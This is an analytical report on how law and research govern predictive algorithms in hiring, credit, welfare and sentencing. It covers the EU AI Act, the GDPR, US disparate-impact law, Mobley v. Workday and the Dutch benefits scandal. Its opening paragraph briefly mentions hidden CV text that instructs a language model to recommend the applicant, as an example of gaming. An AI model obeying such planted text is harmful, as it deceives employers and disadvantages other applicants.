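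The Act addresses gaming only as a security problem. It requires makers to protect their systems against outsiders who exploit weaknesses, including by submitting inputs designed to make a model err. This would probably cover hidden text in a CV that instructs a language model to recommend the applicant. It would not cover parents who buy books to get their child into a school, because they supply true information and don't break into the system.

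### Predicting crime from a profile

Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned the use of AI systems to predict whether a person will commit a crime "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on their personality traits. Profiling here means the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment of a person's involvement in a crime if that assessment already rests on verifiable facts linked to the crime.

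The Act's preamble bases the ban on the presumption of innocence, under which people should be judged on what they have done. The ban would therefore apply even to an accurate prediction. The word "solely" limits the ban, so a tool that combines a profile with other evidence about a person goes on the high-risk list instead, and its maker must meet the duties on data and accuracy.

### Wrong decisions about one person

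Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

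Organisations could once avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having one company calculate a score and another use it to make the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, sold credit scores to banks. When a bank refused someone a loan, SCHUFA could say that the bank had decided, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that SCHUFA itself makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which a lender "draws strongly". In the case before the court, a low score almost always led to refusal.

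In February 2025, in a case about a mobile phone contract, the same court ruled that an explanation must describe the procedure and principles the company actually applied, in a way that lets the person understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over a complicated formula is not enough. If the company claims a trade secret, a court or regulator weighs that claim against the person's right to an explanation.

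In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR. The new wording would present the article as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed, and would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Britain has gone further with its own version of the rule. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally permits significant automated decisions, provided that people can learn of them and contest them, and keeps the stricter rule mainly for sensitive data.

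The right to contest is particularly useful when the recorded features leave out a decisive fact, such as the broken leg in Meehl's example, because a human reviewer can learn of it. A reviewer who receives no new facts has only the same weak evidence as the computer. The SCHUFA ruling depends on how heavily the lender relies on the score, so it helps less when the score was one influence among several. It is also unclear whether Article 22 would have covered Amsterdam's welfare pilot, in which a flag led to an investigation by an official rather than directly to a refusal.

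### Unequal results

American employment law has two theories of discrimination. One covers intentional discrimination, such as refusing to hire women. The other, disparate impact, covers neutral practices that disadvantage one group more than others. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, where a company required a high-school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to doing the jobs well, and both excluded Black applicants at a higher rate than white applicants. Congress wrote the theory into Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination, in 1991.

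A claim has three steps, which the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out.

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes unequal results by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less unequal results.

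Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for jobs, and a learned rule selects 150 of the men (30%) and 100 of the women (20%). The women's selection rate is two-thirds of the men's, and federal guidelines generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of disparate impact, so the employer would have to defend the rule. The employer might show that 70% of the selected applicants would do the job well, compared with 40% of those rejected. The women could reply with a different model that selects equally good workers, 130 of them men and 120 women. Finding such an alternative should be easier for a learned rule than for a traditional test, because developers can often find many models of about equal accuracy.

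Now suppose the employer draws lots and selects 125 men and 125 women. Only 47.5% of those selected would do the job well, the same share as among all 1,000 applicants. But the claim fails at the first step because the results are equal, so the employer never has to show that the lottery predicts anything. Under this law, the employer would have to justify a useful rule if its results were unequal.

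The theory covers several failures indirectly. Unrepresentative data or a biased target will often produce unequal results, and the employer must then explain, at the second step, what the rule measures. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal bodies adopted in 1978, describe how to do this. An employer can show, for instance, that scores correlate with important parts of the job. Under the Guidelines, employers should also check supervisors' ratings for racial and sexual bias before using them as the measure of success, a kind of test of the target that few other laws contain.

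### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The US government has largely stopped enforcing this theory. An executive order in April 2025 told agencies to abandon it, and the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, then dropped it, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026).

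On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the EEOC that its guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. The opinion keeps the three steps of a disparate-impact case but changes what each side has to prove.

| Step | EEOC's guidelines | Office of Legal Counsel's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The employer looks for the part of its process that causes the gap | The applicant must prove that one specific practice caused the gap |
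| Justification | The employer validates the practice, usually with a study | The practice need only be a reasonable way to serve a valid purpose, and tests are presumed job-related |
| Alternative | The employer considers less unequal methods when it validates | The applicant must prove that the alternative is equally effective, including in cost |

The Office of Legal Counsel's main argument is that employers who fear liability for unequal results will make decisions by race to avoid such results. It cites New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded the results of a fire department promotion exam because White firefighters had done better. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that discarding the results was itself discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case. The office concludes that disparate impact can survive only as a way to expose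 practices that were probably intended to discriminate.

That conclusion is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, in which the Supreme Court ruled against the company even though it accepted that the company had no discriminatory intent. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that the risk of intentional discrimination in that case was serious. The disagreement matters more for learned rules, because their worst biases are often unintended. An algorithm that predicted cost ranked Black patients too low, and this could happen without anyone wishing them harm. A test for likely intent would miss a similar mistake in hiring, unless the applicant could identify something else to predict that served the employer just as well.

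The opinion also criticises validation itself. It counts 34 "essential" items of documentation for a study that compares scores with job performance, and considers this burden far heavier than the law allows. The opinion is right that small employers struggle with such requirements. But a company that sells one model to thousands of employers can spread the cost of a study across them, and the presumption that tests are job-related would excuse that company from doing one. The Justice Department summarises the new standard as showing that a practice is "reasonable, useful, or helps serve a valid business purpose".

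Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* notes that the opinion binds only the EEOC. It isn't a court ruling and doesn't change the statute, so applicants can still sue, and judges will decide whether to follow its reasoning. The opinion also doesn't address age discrimination, since a different statute covers age and the constitutional objection is weaker there.

The EEOC may soon rescind the Guidelines. It planned to do so in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that it has sent the rescission to the White House for review. National Law Review notes that employers who are sued would still have to prove business necessity, but would have no official method for doing so. Courts may continue to use the Guidelines' principles, which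 rest on decades of research into testing.

Two related proposals would make unequal results harder to find. The first would end employers' duty to keep records that allow them to analyse their selection methods by race and sex. The second, from the EEOC (2026), would end the annual reports in which larger employers count their staff by race, sex and type of job. Without data on each person's group, nobody can carry out the first step of a claim or most of the checks for unrepresentative data.

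Credit regulation has changed in the same way. In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule, effective July 21, that removes the "effects test", the equivalent of disparate impact, from its regulation on equal credit opportunity. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), the bureau adopted the rule as proposed after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact when supervising lenders.

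The bureau argues that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, unlike the Fair Housing Act, never allowed disparate-impact claims, which are based on effects. The old regulation, first published in 1977, stated that Congress had intended an effects test, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. The change matters most for credit cards, car loans and personal loans, because mortgage lenders can still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. State laws are also unaffected, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026).

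### Mobley v. Workday

Federal agencies no longer pursue disparate impact claims, so the most important test of how disparate impact law applies to learned rules is a private lawsuit. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He alleged that employers using its screening tools had rejected him for more than 100 jobs, in one case at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied.

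Workday replied that it sells software and does not do the hiring. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims continue. She ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent of its customers, because they had allegedly delegated to its software the traditional job of rejecting or advancing applicants. The ruling matters because one vendor's error can harm the same applicant at several employers, as Cen and Raghavan describe.

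On May 16, 2025, the judge provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which people aged 40 and over can join. More than 15,000 have joined. She has also allowed claims under California law because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. The plaintiffs now also want to bring class actions over race, sex, age and disability, which would cover everyone in each class without their having to join.

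In two filings on November 10, 2026, Workday asked the judge to reject the proposed classes and break up the age collective (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). Workday says the classes would include millions of applicants to hundreds of employers over six years. The plaintiffs challenge three features: one compares CVs with job advertisements, another measures how well an application matches a vacancy, and a third finds past applicants for recruiters. According to Workday, two companies built these features and trained them on different data, and each customer decides whether and how to use them. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people who joined the collective. The hearing is set for March 9, 2027 (Mills, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, 2026). If Workday wins, members of the collective would have to sue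 individually.

No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate. Workday's objection has some merit, because a feature that one employer ignores and another uses as a strict cut-off may produce quite different results. But it also shows how hard the first step of a claim is for applicants, who must identify the practice that caused the gap while the vendor and the employer hold the records of which features scored whom. If the plaintiffs succeed at that step, Workday or its customers would have to show that the scores relate to the work. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion doesn't directly help Workday with the age claim, because the opinion doesn't cover age.

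### City and state rules

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an annual bias audit of some automated hiring tools. An independent auditor compares groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, dividing each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants that it uses the tool. In the earlier example, the ratio for women would be 0.67 under the learned rule and 1 under the lottery. The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require the audit to check whether the selected applicants turn out to be good at the job.

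Mills reports that the city can fine employers up to $1,500 a day for each violation, but it has barely enforced the law. The state comptroller's audit of December 2025 found that the responsible department had received only two complaints in about two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. Relying on complaints works poorly here because applicants rarely know that software rejected them.

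Connecticut's law SB 5, in effect since October 1, 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to Mills. That provision helps people who can already show discrimination, but it doesn't require anyone to look for it.

In 2024 Colorado passed a broader law requiring developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, assess each system's impact every year, and let people correct their data and appeal to a human. In 2025 the legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 30, 2026, to allow time to rewrite it, so employers can't rely on the 2024 text for their current duties.

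California has two sets of rules. Employment regulations in force since October 2025 confirm that the state's discrimination law covers automated systems, and require employers to keep the related records for four years. A court may consider whether an employer tested for bias, so employers have a reason to test even though the regulations don't require it. The state's privacy regulations add duties from January 1, 2027, for businesses that let software replace human judgment in significant decisions such as hiring and lending. These businesses must give notice, explain how the system works and, with exceptions, let people opt out. An employer that uses a tool only to assess candidates' ability need not offer an opt-out if the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. This is one of the few American provisions that make it legally relevant whether a hiring tool works,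 even if its results are equal across groups.

### Proof that the rule works

American and European laws contain much less about whether a rule measures the right thing, predicts better than a simple alternative, or leads to better outcomes, though they address all three to some extent.

The AI Act comes closest to addressing the choice of target, meaning what a system is trained to predict. Article 10 requires developers to set out their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". Their technical documentation must also state what the system is designed to optimise and why its performance measures are appropriate. A company selling a cost prediction as a measure of need would have to record that assumption, and a regulator could then question it. But the Act doesn't expressly require the company to compare its scores with a separate measure of need, the comparison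 that exposed the bias in the care-management algorithm. The American Guidelines, which the EEOC intends to withdraw, do require evidence about the target, but only after unequal results have appeared.

None of these laws requires a comparison with a simple rule. The AI Act requires "appropriate" accuracy and tests against thresholds that the developer sets in advance, so a complex model can pass without anyone trying a four-feature one. American credit regulation is stricter for lenders that want to count age in a score. They must build the scoring system from data on creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants, validate it by accepted statistical methods and revalidate it periodically. A system that met this standard could still predict little better than a short list of obvious facts. The GDPR provides an indirect way to challenge needlessly complex models, because it limits personal data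 to what is necessary for the purpose. If four facts predict as well as several thousand, an organisation will struggle to justify using the rest, though a regulator would have to make that argument case by case.

Medical devices are the clearest case where the law requires evidence of outcomes. European law requires their makers to show, from clinical evidence, that the benefits to patients outweigh the risks. Nothing comparable applies to software that ranks jobseekers or pupils. Under the AI Act, public bodies and some private users must assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. The assessment covers possible harms and the plans for dealing with them, but not whether the system achieves anything. Monitoring after release checks the system's performance and its compliance with the Act. Such a check would show an improvement at the employment office that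 stopped training people with long gaps in their work history, because its model's AUC rose even though more people stayed unemployed.

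## Who should have to prove that such a system is fit to use?

The burden of proof determines what happens when nobody has good evidence. If critics must prove that a system does harm, an untested system stays in use, whereas if the developer must prove that it works, officials go on making the decisions as before. American discrimination law is closer to the first arrangement, since applicants have to show unequal results before an employer has to justify its practices. Several researchers want to move the burden to the organisations that build and use these systems.

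### A presumption against predicting people's futures

Wang and colleagues argue that any system that makes decisions about individuals by predicting their futures is illegitimate by default. They reason that the public has accepted such systems because developers promise accuracy, fairness and efficiency. The seven flaws in their review undermine those promises. These flaws arise from the ordinary steps of building a system, so a new system probably has them too. Its developer should therefore have to answer all seven objections before anyone uses it. Wang and colleagues have written 27 questions for this purpose.

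The presumption against using such a system can be overcome. A travel agency that predicts who might book a holiday needs little justification for sending advertisements. More justification is needed when a government makes the decision, when people can't go elsewhere, when the consequences are severe, and when the decision imposes a burden such as detention. A flawed system may still be legitimate if every alternative, including having no system, would leave the flaws in place or do other serious harm. One alternative is a partial lottery, which picks at random among applicants who meet a minimum standard.

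The evidence for the presumption is uneven. Wang and colleagues chose their eight cases partly because they were well documented, so the cases are not a representative sample. They rate the evidence as concrete for 22 of the 56 combinations of case and flaw, and as partial for the other 34. For one case, a life insurance score, the evidence is partial for all seven flaws. These cases are a good reason to question a new system, but a weaker reason to expect it to fail.

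The case for a presumption also depends on how much harm mistakes would do. Suppose an agency sees a 60% chance that a new system would prevent 100 wrongful decisions a year and a 40% chance that it would cause 200 more. If the agency adopts the system immediately and never checks it, it can expect 100 extra wrongful decisions over five years. If it spends the first year on a trial and then keeps the system only if it works, it can expect to prevent 240. If the chance that the system is good were 95%, the agency could expect to prevent 425 by adopting it immediately and 380 by running the trial first. The review in effect gives reasons why nobody should start with that much confidence.

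### Do the objections apply equally to human judgment?

Most of the seven objections also apply to a person making the same decision.

| Objection | Does it apply to a human decision-maker? |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | Yes. A judge may foresee a missed court date without knowing whether a reminder would prevent it |
| The target differs from the goal | Often. An interviewer may reward confidence instead of good work |
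| The setting changes | Yes, although a person may notice the change |
| Life outcomes are hard to predict | Yes |
| Errors differ between groups | Yes |
| People cannot contest the decision | Less so. A person can listen to a fact that no form asks about |
| People game the criteria | Yes. Applicants rehearse for interviews |

William Grove and co-authors reviewed 136 comparisons and found that formulas tended to be more accurate than human judgment. In 1989 Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl gave one reason for this advantage: a formula always gives the same result for the same facts, whereas a person's conclusion can vary with tiredness or recent experience.

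This record is only a partial answer to the case against prediction. It compares how well each side forecasts a chosen outcome, so it can't show that the outcome was the right one to predict or that acting on the forecast helped anyone. It also gives little support to complicated models. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which a formula with two features nearly matched COMPAS, whose developer had 137 features available.

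Another defense of algorithms, made by Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein, is that they make discrimination easier to detect. An investigator can examine a rule's target and training data and run it again with different inputs, but can't do this with a manager's mind. The care-management study shows this advantage, but its researchers had access to the scores and records. The journalists who audited Rotterdam's welfare model spent two years seeking such access. This defense therefore also supports requiring the owners of algorithms to keep the records and open them to inspection.

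Ludwig and Mullainathan add that algorithms and people are fallible, and that poor design explains many of the algorithms' failures. The care-management algorithm fits this view, since a better target removed most of its bias. Wang and colleagues' claim that technical changes cannot avoid any of the seven flaws is too strong for that case. The claim is more convincing for weak signals, since better methods added little in the Dutch and American prediction contests.

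*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a textbook chapter that shares two authors with Wang and colleagues' paper, rejects the comparison between software and a single human mind. Institutions rarely let one person decide alone about jobs, loans or college places. They use fixed procedures, stated reasons and appeals because individuals are erratic. In the chapter's account, a decision can be arbitrary because it is inconsistent or because it follows a consistent rule for no good reason, such as picking a running team by shoe colour. Software prevents inconsistency but can apply a pointless rule without exception.

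Written policies can be poorly reasoned too. The chapter cites research on American housing authorities that gave veterans priority over households with especially heavy rents. Helping those households seemed closer to the policy's purpose, but officials rarely explained their choice. They would have had to name a target if they had used a learned rule.

A fair comparison therefore covers both procedures as a whole, including their staff, reasons and appeals. The organisation is best placed to make it because it holds the records of both.

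### The right to be an exception

Cen and Raghavan argue that a decision-maker must meet the burden of proof separately for each person it judges. In their view, even if a rule is accurate on average, the decision-maker must have good grounds for believing that a person is not an exception to it before doing that person serious harm. The greater the possible harm, the stronger the grounds must be.

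Two other factors determine whether the grounds are strong enough. Individualisation is how much relevant information about the person the rule uses. Uncertainty is what remains unknown, either because nobody collected the facts or because nobody could know them yet.

Suppose a court has records of 2,000 past defendants who share a set of features, and 600 of them (30%) committed another crime. The court knows this rate well, with a standard error of about one percentage point. But the other 70% did not reoffend, and nothing in the records distinguishes them from those who did. The developer then adds ten yes-or-no facts to make the rule more individual. These facts can combine in 1,024 ways, so there are only about two past defendants per combination. The rule now takes more of each defendant's details into account, but its estimates are much less certain unless it also uses data from people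 with other combinations.

Cen and Raghavan apply their idea to the case of Eric Loomis, whom Wisconsin charged in 2013 in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The court consulted a risk score whose method was a trade secret, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision. Loomis argued that the score violated his rights to an individualised sentence and to accurate information, and that it unlawfully used his gender. The state's Supreme Court rejected his challenge in 2016, reasoning that gender made the tool more accurate and that Loomis could have checked the information about himself.

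Cen and Raghavan object that accuracy is an average, and that Loomis could not have learned whether the rule suited him by checking his own data. Under their proposal, the decision-maker would have had to do three things before using the score.

1. Assess the harm, in this case years in prison.
2. Justify how individual the score was, for example by listing its inputs and showing that it was calibrated for finer groups of defendants.
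3. Show that the judge received a meaningful account of the remaining uncertainty, such as how many people with the same score did not reoffend.

If the decision-maker had skipped a step, Loomis could have challenged the decision without having to prove that the score was wrong, which is something a jailed person can rarely prove. The decision-maker could have replied that a better assessment would have taken too many resources or harmed others disproportionately. Loomis could still have won by proposing a better procedure without those drawbacks.

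Cen and Raghavan leave open the difficult questions of how to measure harm and how much certainty a given harm requires. They advise choosing the less harmful option when in doubt, but in a bail hearing, detention harms the defendant and release may harm someone else.

Dawes, Faust and Meehl warned that people who may override a formula tend to see too many exceptions, and most of the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied did so. This counts against letting officials replace a score with their own forecast, but less against the right itself, which calls for more caution when any forecast is uncertain. Overrides are easiest to defend when the official can name a specific fact that the rule did not use, such as the professor's broken leg.

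### Evidence of validity before use

Coston and colleagues want organisations to show that a predictive model suits the task before they deploy it. They criticise ethics checklists of steps to complete before release, because this format presupposes that the model will be released. They sketch a set of questions instead, using the example of a child welfare hotline whose staff decide which reports to investigate.

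1. What would the agency ask an oracle that knew the future? It might ask whether this child will suffer harm or neglect within a year.
2. How do the recorded outcomes differ from the oracle's answer? The agency knows whether someone reports each child again, but people are more likely to report poor families and families of colour at any level of risk. Records of removal from home suffer from selective labels.
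3. Does the score agree with another measure of the same thing?
4. Why should each feature bear on the outcome? A tool that claims to predict criminality from faces fails at this point.
5. How do the people in the data differ from those the agency will score? A new law that requires sports coaches to report suspicions would change who appears in the reports.
6. What benefit does the agency expect, and does it outweigh the faults it has found?

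Research on Allegheny County's screening tool illustrates the kind of evidence that can help show a system is fit to use. The tool predicts whether a child will be removed from home, and researchers found that children with high scores were also more likely to need hospital treatment for injuries. Hospital records are a useful check because they do not depend on the agency's own decision to remove a child. The finding isn't conclusive, since neglect may cause no injury and a second measure can share the faults of the first.

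A high accuracy figure would not count as proof that a system is fit to use if it covered only people whose outcomes are known. Coston and colleagues report that in consumer lending, differences in predictions between groups looked notably smaller among approved applicants, whose repayment can be observed, than among all applicants.

This standard is easier to apply than a general presumption because it specifies what evidence a developer must produce. But the people answering the questions would include those who want to use the system. Coston and colleagues suggest review by an independent board, like the committees that approve research on human subjects, though they expect reviewers might judge similar systems differently. They had not tested the questions in practice.

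### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In 2021 the Dutch government resigned after its benefits agency wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. Wang and colleagues describe an algorithm that wrongly accused 30,000 parents, who had no way to challenge it. Official reports describe a smaller role for the algorithm and a larger one for officials.

Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter from the finance ministry to parliament, explains how the model worked. From April 2013 to November 2019, it gave new and changed applications for rent and childcare benefit a monthly score between 0 and 1 for the risk of errors. It was trained on thousands of applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect. Its features included income, debts, the number of children and the distance to the childcare provider. Lacking Dutch nationality raised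 the score until the agency removed that feature, in October 2018 for childcare benefit and after April 2019 for rent benefit. The average score was 0.05. Each month the agency sent staff as many of the highest-scoring applications as they had time to check.

The officials did not know an application's score or why the model had selected it. They checked the application against the legal requirements and asked for documents if something seemed wrong. If a parent did not send the documents, or the agency failed to record them properly, the official could wrongly cut the benefit. New applicants sometimes waited months for their first payment. The law was so strict that a small mistake could leave a family owing a large sum.

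The agency later studied the consequences in *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (Dienst Toeslagen, 2024). The model had selected nearly 93,000 applications, about 26,000 of them for childcare benefit, and officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of cases. Of the more than 80,000 people selected, about 5,500 are officially recognised as victims of the scandal. If 30,000 parents were wrongly accused, most of them must have been harmed by something other than the model's selection.

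The study found no sign that officials treated these people more harshly than people selected in other ways. In the samples, officials sent a reminder to 71 of the 221 parents selected by the model who did not fully answer a request for information (32%), compared with 14 of 197 in the comparison group for childcare benefit (7%). But that comparison group had also come under suspicion, because its members received large benefits, and the comparison group for rent benefit proved unsuitable. The agency was also reviewing its own conduct, although two outside professors checked the design and results. At most, the study shows that the model selected people for a process that was harsh for others too.

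The model still influenced who entered that process. According to the Ministerie van Financiën, single parents, people without Dutch nationality and families with incomes under €20,000 were overrepresented among the 1,000 highest scores for childcare benefit. Part of this pattern arises because poorer families receive larger benefits, but the ministry could not rule out bias.

A routine accuracy check could have made the model look successful. If officials changed 60% to 70% of the selected applications, an evaluator might treat that share as the model's positive predictive value. Yet some of those changes were wrong, and the agency trained the model further on the officials' verdicts, so an application from a parent whose documents went missing could become a training example of an incorrect application.

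Parents could not effectively contest a score that even the official on their case had not seen. They could contest the decision, but the selected applications led to only 3,700 formal objections and 334 appeals. Formal rights did not guarantee a fair hearing either. *Blind voor mens en recht*, the report of the parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy and public services, concluded that all three branches of the state, including the courts, had been blind to people and to the law. Requiring the agency only to validate the model would have missed much of the harm. The agency would also have had to show that its checks reached correct decisions and that people could get wrong ones reversed.

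The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. It fined the tax administration €2.75 million for data violations, according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*. Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024) reports the authority's view that "very little has changed" since the inquiry into the scandal. In 2025 the authority challenged about half of the tax administration's algorithms as unsubstantiated, according to *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service* (2025) by the campaign group Bits of Freedom. The tax administration considers that conclusion exaggerated.

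### When many institutions use the same rule

A Dutch parent had only one benefits agency to deal with. A jobseeker rejected by one employer can apply to another, but this helps less if both use the same rule. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) reports that over 60% of the Fortune 100, a list of the largest American companies, used the same service to screen CVs.

Suppose each of three lenders wrongly refuses 10% of creditworthy applicants. If their errors are independent, all three refuse only 0.1% of these applicants (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they share one rule, all three refuse the same 10%. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) measures this difference by dividing the actual share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the errors were independent. For the lenders who share a rule, the result is 100, although no lender has become less accurate.

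Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that in hiring, a shared rule doesn't increase the number of people left without work. Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates. The first firm takes its favorite, and the second takes its favorite of the remaining two. If rankings are random, each candidate has a one-third chance of missing out, whether the firms share a ranking (2 of the 6 possible rankings) or use separate ones (12 of the 36 possible pairs).

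This reply works because the number of jobs is fixed. If lenders accept everyone below a certain risk, more people can get a loan from at least one lender when each lender uses its own rule. Hedden and Raghavan accept that the same is true of hiring when employers take everyone above a fixed score. They also doubt that a shared rule would exclude the same people year after year, since a good rule would take new qualifications and recent work into account. But the rule could keep excluding someone it misjudges because of a fact that doesn't change.

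Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that a shared rule can also lower the overall quality of decisions, even if it is more accurate than any one firm's own method, because separate judgments together contain more information. In Hedden and Raghavan's hiring simulations, one ranking that averaged many independent estimates did best, separate rankings did almost as well, and a single shared estimate did worst. The averaged ranking may be too expensive to build.

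Hedden and Raghavan find a related objection most compelling: users of a shared rule may stop learning. In another simulation, 1,000 people each chose in turn between two options, always taking the one with the better record so far. If the better option had an unlucky start, people who shared one record could abandon it and never discover their mistake. The population identified the better option more often when it was split into groups that kept separate records. Similarly, if every employer rejects a certain kind of applicant, none will have evidence that such people do the job well.

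A shared rule is easier to investigate in one respect, because everyone's results come from a single ranking. But each employer sees only its own applicants, so finding people whom the rule rejects everywhere requires combining records from many employers, which often only the vendor can do. The more of a market one rule covers, the stronger the case for making its vendor do this check, and for having some employers hire a few rejected applicants to find out whether the rule was right to reject them.
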